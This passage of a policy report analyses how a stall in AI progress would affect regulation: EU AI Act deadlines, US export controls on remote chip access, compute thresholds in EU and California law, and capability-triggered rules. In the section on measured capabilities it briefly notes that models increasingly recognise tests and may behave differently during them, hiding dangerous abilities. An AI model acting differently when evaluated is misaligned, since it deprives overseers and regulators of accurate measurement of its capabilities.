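Collingridge advised making reversible decisions instead of trying to better predict a technology's effects. During a plateau, a government could follow this advice by requiring hospitals or tax offices to be able to replace their AI systems. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* argues that Collingridge's dilemma isn't a true dilemma. For AI on a plateau, that may depend on whether evidence about its effects accumulates faster than society's dependence on it.

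### Legal timetables and stalls of two or five years

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026 an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

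The EU was also waiting for complements to its AI rules. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the technical standards that show companies how to comply were late, as were the national bodies that oversee compliance.

For stand-alone systems, the postponement lasts 16 months. At METR's latest pace, time horizons would double about 4.4 times in that period, a 22-fold increase. If a plateau stretched the doubling time to a year, they would grow only 2.5-fold, so the delay would matter much less.

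International rules take longer. In November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons. They gave experts two years to write a text but left open whether it would be binding (*U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, The Science Diplomat, November 2026). The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement.

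The US and China have agreed on less. In September 2026 the US announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. After the two presidents met in November, the US Treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this, according to Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*

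The table assumes that a stall begins in December 2026. Its two 2030 dates come from the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

| Rule | Date | When a two-year stall ends | When a five-year stall ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | December 2027 | in force for a year | in force for four years |
| EU duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2028 | in force for four months | in force for over three years |
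| EU duties for public authorities' older high-risk systems | August 2030 | not in force | in force for 16 months |
| EU duties for AI in the bloc's large IT systems | end of 2030 | not in force | in force for almost a year |
| UN rules on autonomous weapons | text due about November 2028 | a text at most | possible, if states accept the text quickly |
| US–China understanding on military AI | none | nothing to enforce | unknown |

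A two-year stall would be long enough for the main EU duties to start but too short to learn much from them. A five-year stall would leave time to correct mistakes, and perhaps to turn a UN text into law.

The EU dates don't apply to every system, because Article 111 of the Act generally exempts systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. If models stopped improving, companies would have less reason to redesign their products, so some older systems could stay exempt throughout a plateau.

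The amendment did not defer the obligations that already apply to general-purpose AI models, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. These are the duties most relevant to future capabilities.

### Chip supply as a point of control

Which rules would work depends on why AI progress had stalled. If investors had withdrawn, failing companies would be selling chips cheaply, so controls on new chips would achieve little. If chips were scarce, governments could act through a handful of suppliers. One company makes EUV machines, three make high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC makes most of the leading AI processors.

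The US has used this point of control against China since October 2022, but with a large gap. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that its export rules did not cover providing computing power over a network. Chinese companies could therefore rent chips abroad that they weren't allowed to import.

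A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows the gap. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to bring controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments. BIS filed it three days before it took effect, which was possible because an "interim final" rule skips much of the normal process (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Deciding to act took much longer, four years from the first chip controls.

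Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that, under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

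"A large amount" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score on this measure is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 16,000. The threshold is therefore about 750 H100s or 300 GB200 processors, and that many GB200s fill roughly four of Nvidia's 72-processor racks.

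A developer with 750 H100s running at full speed on 8-bit numbers would need about two and a half months to do 10^25 operations and about two years to do 10^26. Both would take twice as long with 16-bit numbers. The rule therefore allows experiments and modest training runs, but not training a large model or serving millions of users. Barnett projected that by 2028 developing the median new algorithm would take hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, only slightly above the threshold. Since Chinese laboratories also have chips at home, Barnett doubts that export controls will slow their algorithmic research.

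The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US sees a high risk of diversion. Customers headquartered in the US are exempt if the supplier reports the transaction. Suppliers reacted within weeks. According to press reports that Nanos and colleagues cite, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks paused loans for related projects.

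But the rule has several weaknesses. The licence requirement for data centres depends on what the supplier knows about its customers. Data centres count together only if they are linked to work as one, so a company could stay below the threshold by renting from several unconnected operators. Nanos and colleagues say Chinese companies can still build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad.

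Smuggling is another. China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. Much of the gap is innocent, because China counts servers by where they were made and Taiwan by where they were first shipped. Nanos and colleagues suspect that servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia contain AI chips, because they cost an average of 350,000 to 450,000 dollars each, far more than ordinary servers.

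US policy has also changed direction repeatedly. In January 2025 the government announced worldwide licensing for AI chips, and four months later it said it would not enforce the plan. In January 2026 it began deciding licences for one class of chip case by case instead of refusing most of them, under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). In May it had to remind exporters that a 2023 licence requirement still covered Chinese-owned companies abroad, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports. It announced the November tightening in the week of President Trump's trip to China, according to Wright's *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips* (2026). A five-year plateau would outlast the present administration, so chip controls might not last as long as the shortage that made them effective.

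A shortage also makes export licences a way of rationing chips, since every advanced chip has a buyer. The January 2026 rule, as printed in the Federal Register, allows exports to China only if they don't take factory capacity from US customers, and limits shipments of each product to half the volume sold for use in the US.

### Thresholds that count operations

If better algorithms kept AI advancing on existing chips, rules based on computing power would gradually miss capable models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations (Article 51). The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those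 used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its strictest duties apply only to developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million.

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so some of the world's most capable models are below California's threshold, though they may be above the EU's.

The EU's threshold will also become outdated. The table shows how long it would be until 10^25 operations could produce a model that takes 10^26 today. The last two rows use the assumptions from the earlier example of a hundredfold increase, in which algorithmic progress starts at sixfold a year and then depends on compute for experiments.

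| Growth of algorithms and compute | Years until a tenth of the operations is enough |
|---|---|
| Algorithms improve sixfold every year | 1.3 |
| Algorithms slow down, factories add the same number of chips each year | 2.7 |
| Algorithms slow down, compute stops growing | 5.0 |

A hardware plateau would make thresholds last longer if researchers need chips to find better algorithms. If they don't, a threshold could become outdated during a two-year stall with no new chips.

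Both laws provide for updates. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law, and it can designate a model below the threshold if other evidence suggests similar capabilities. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes. However, a lower threshold would also cover large, inefficient models that pose little risk.

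Regulators could instead limit research. Barnett considers giving each developer a budget of operations, for example 10^21 a month, which counters built into the chips could enforce. Regulators could also limit the chips a developer may own, using a register and a way to verify each chip's location. Even strict limits would have allowed about half of the innovations in the study, so Barnett thinks governments would have to combine limits with other laws.

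Governments could also control the models themselves. In January 2025 BIS added an export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, as part of the worldwide licensing plan it later declined to enforce. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule formally removed that control. If algorithms turn out to be the main source of progress, the US will have tightened its control of chips while giving up its control of model weights, which was better suited to the problem.

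### Calm or complacency

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If policymakers act early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but people may suffer harm while they wait for conclusive data. People who see a plateau as an opportunity argue that waiting is less dangerous when AI capabilities are barely improving. Legislators could then wait for evidence, test rules on a small scale and repeal the ones that fail.

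Others expect a plateau to weaken support for rules. If new models stopped surprising people, legislators would turn to more urgent business, and companies could argue that the danger had been exaggerated. A chip shortage would also make companies resist some safety measures more strongly, such as mandatory monitoring, which would take up scarce computing power.

Law can also lag for reasons unrelated to AI's speed. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) lists government dysfunction as one cause, and a delay in lithography machines would not fix that. Fast progress doesn't guarantee timely rules either, since the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems while AI was progressing very rapidly.

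Visible harm seems to motivate legislators more strongly. The amendment that postponed those duties also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Legislators adopted the amendment on 8 July 2026, and the ban applied from 2 December, less than five months later. The ban covers systems built to produce such material and systems that predictably produce it because their providers have not taken reasonable precautions. Developers may still build models that can generate images.

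These harms came from the widespread use of models that already existed, so a plateau would not have prevented them. The same is true of AI-assisted fraud and many cyberattacks. A stall in capability is therefore no reason to delay rules on such harms.

During a plateau, dangers that depend on future models would harm no one, so legislators would feel little pressure to address them. Legislators would probably use the time to write better rules for existing AI systems and do much less to prepare for more capable ones.

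### Rules that wait for a measured capability

One way to prepare for the next level is to pass a rule in advance that takes effect when AI reaches a measured capability. People can agree on such a rule even if they disagree about when or whether AI will get there. Those who expect a long plateau would also expect the rule to place no burden on them for years.

AI companies already have voluntary versions of rules that take effect when a model reaches a certain level of ability. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of these practices into law. OpenAI's framework set "High" and "Critical" levels for dangerous abilities such as cyberattacks, with stricter safeguards at each. These levels can matter in practice, since OpenAI has early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level.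 But OpenAI writes the definitions, runs or commissions the tests, and can revise the framework.

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators can assess these capabilities with benchmarks and other technical methods. Training compute above 10^25 floating-point operations only creates a presumption that a model has them. On a plateau, the most advanced models would barely improve while other developers caught up, so the definition would cover more and more models, including some from small companies.

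Measurement is the main weakness of rules tied to AI abilities. Models increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently during them, so a dangerous ability may go undetected. Systematic error could also make METR's time horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3, or about 1.2 doublings. At the present pace, a rule tied to a particular horizon could then take effect about four months too early or too late. If horizons took a year to double, it could be off by about 14 months.

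A plateau makes this timing error longer, but it also gives people time to build better tests and try them on models near the trigger. They would have to keep the tests and inspectors ready through years when the rule had no effect. If an overhang then ended the plateau suddenly, the rule would have to work the first time it was used.

### Whether easing a bottleneck sets the pace of AI

Governments also affect the length of a plateau through industrial policy. In October 2025 the US energy secretary directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to write a rule that would "rapidly accelerate" grid connections for large users such as AI data centres, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Potential Game-Changing Rulemaking for Data Centers and Other High-Demand Loads* (2025). ENR's *Energy Sector Debates New US Rules* reports that the directive gave FERC about six months, although many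 FERC rules take years. States and utilities worried about grid reliability and the cost to other customers.

Such a policy is a decision about AI's pace only if it eases the actual bottleneck. As long as memory is the scarcest input, faster grid connections in one country mostly affect where companies install their chips. A subsidy for memory plants would have a larger effect on AI's pace. In the example of a hundredfold increase in effective compute, a government that paid for enough new capacity to restore 2.5-fold yearly growth would shorten the research window by almost three years, even if that was not its goal.

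Governments have other reasons to subsidise chip factories. Phones and cars need chips too, and a factory at home protects a country against a blockade or an export ban. It also brings a supplier under that country's law, which could make later rules easier to enforce. Withholding subsidies would affect the pace of AI progress too, particularly if a rival country was paying for its own factories.

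Public support can come with conditions. *Speed for Security Bargain for AI Data Centers*, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes faster grid connections for data centres that can cut their power use when electricity is scarce and that adopt strong security measures. Governments could attach similar conditions to chip subsidies, such as safety testing by the companies that buy the chips. Governments would have the most bargaining power during a shortage and less as supply recovered.

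Building a factory is also much harder to reverse than a licence rule, so it is the kind of commitment Collingridge warned about. A new leading-edge plant takes four to five years to build. If a government paid for one at the start of a two-year stall, the stall would end two to three years before the plant opened, and the subsidy would instead speed up AI in the years that followed.
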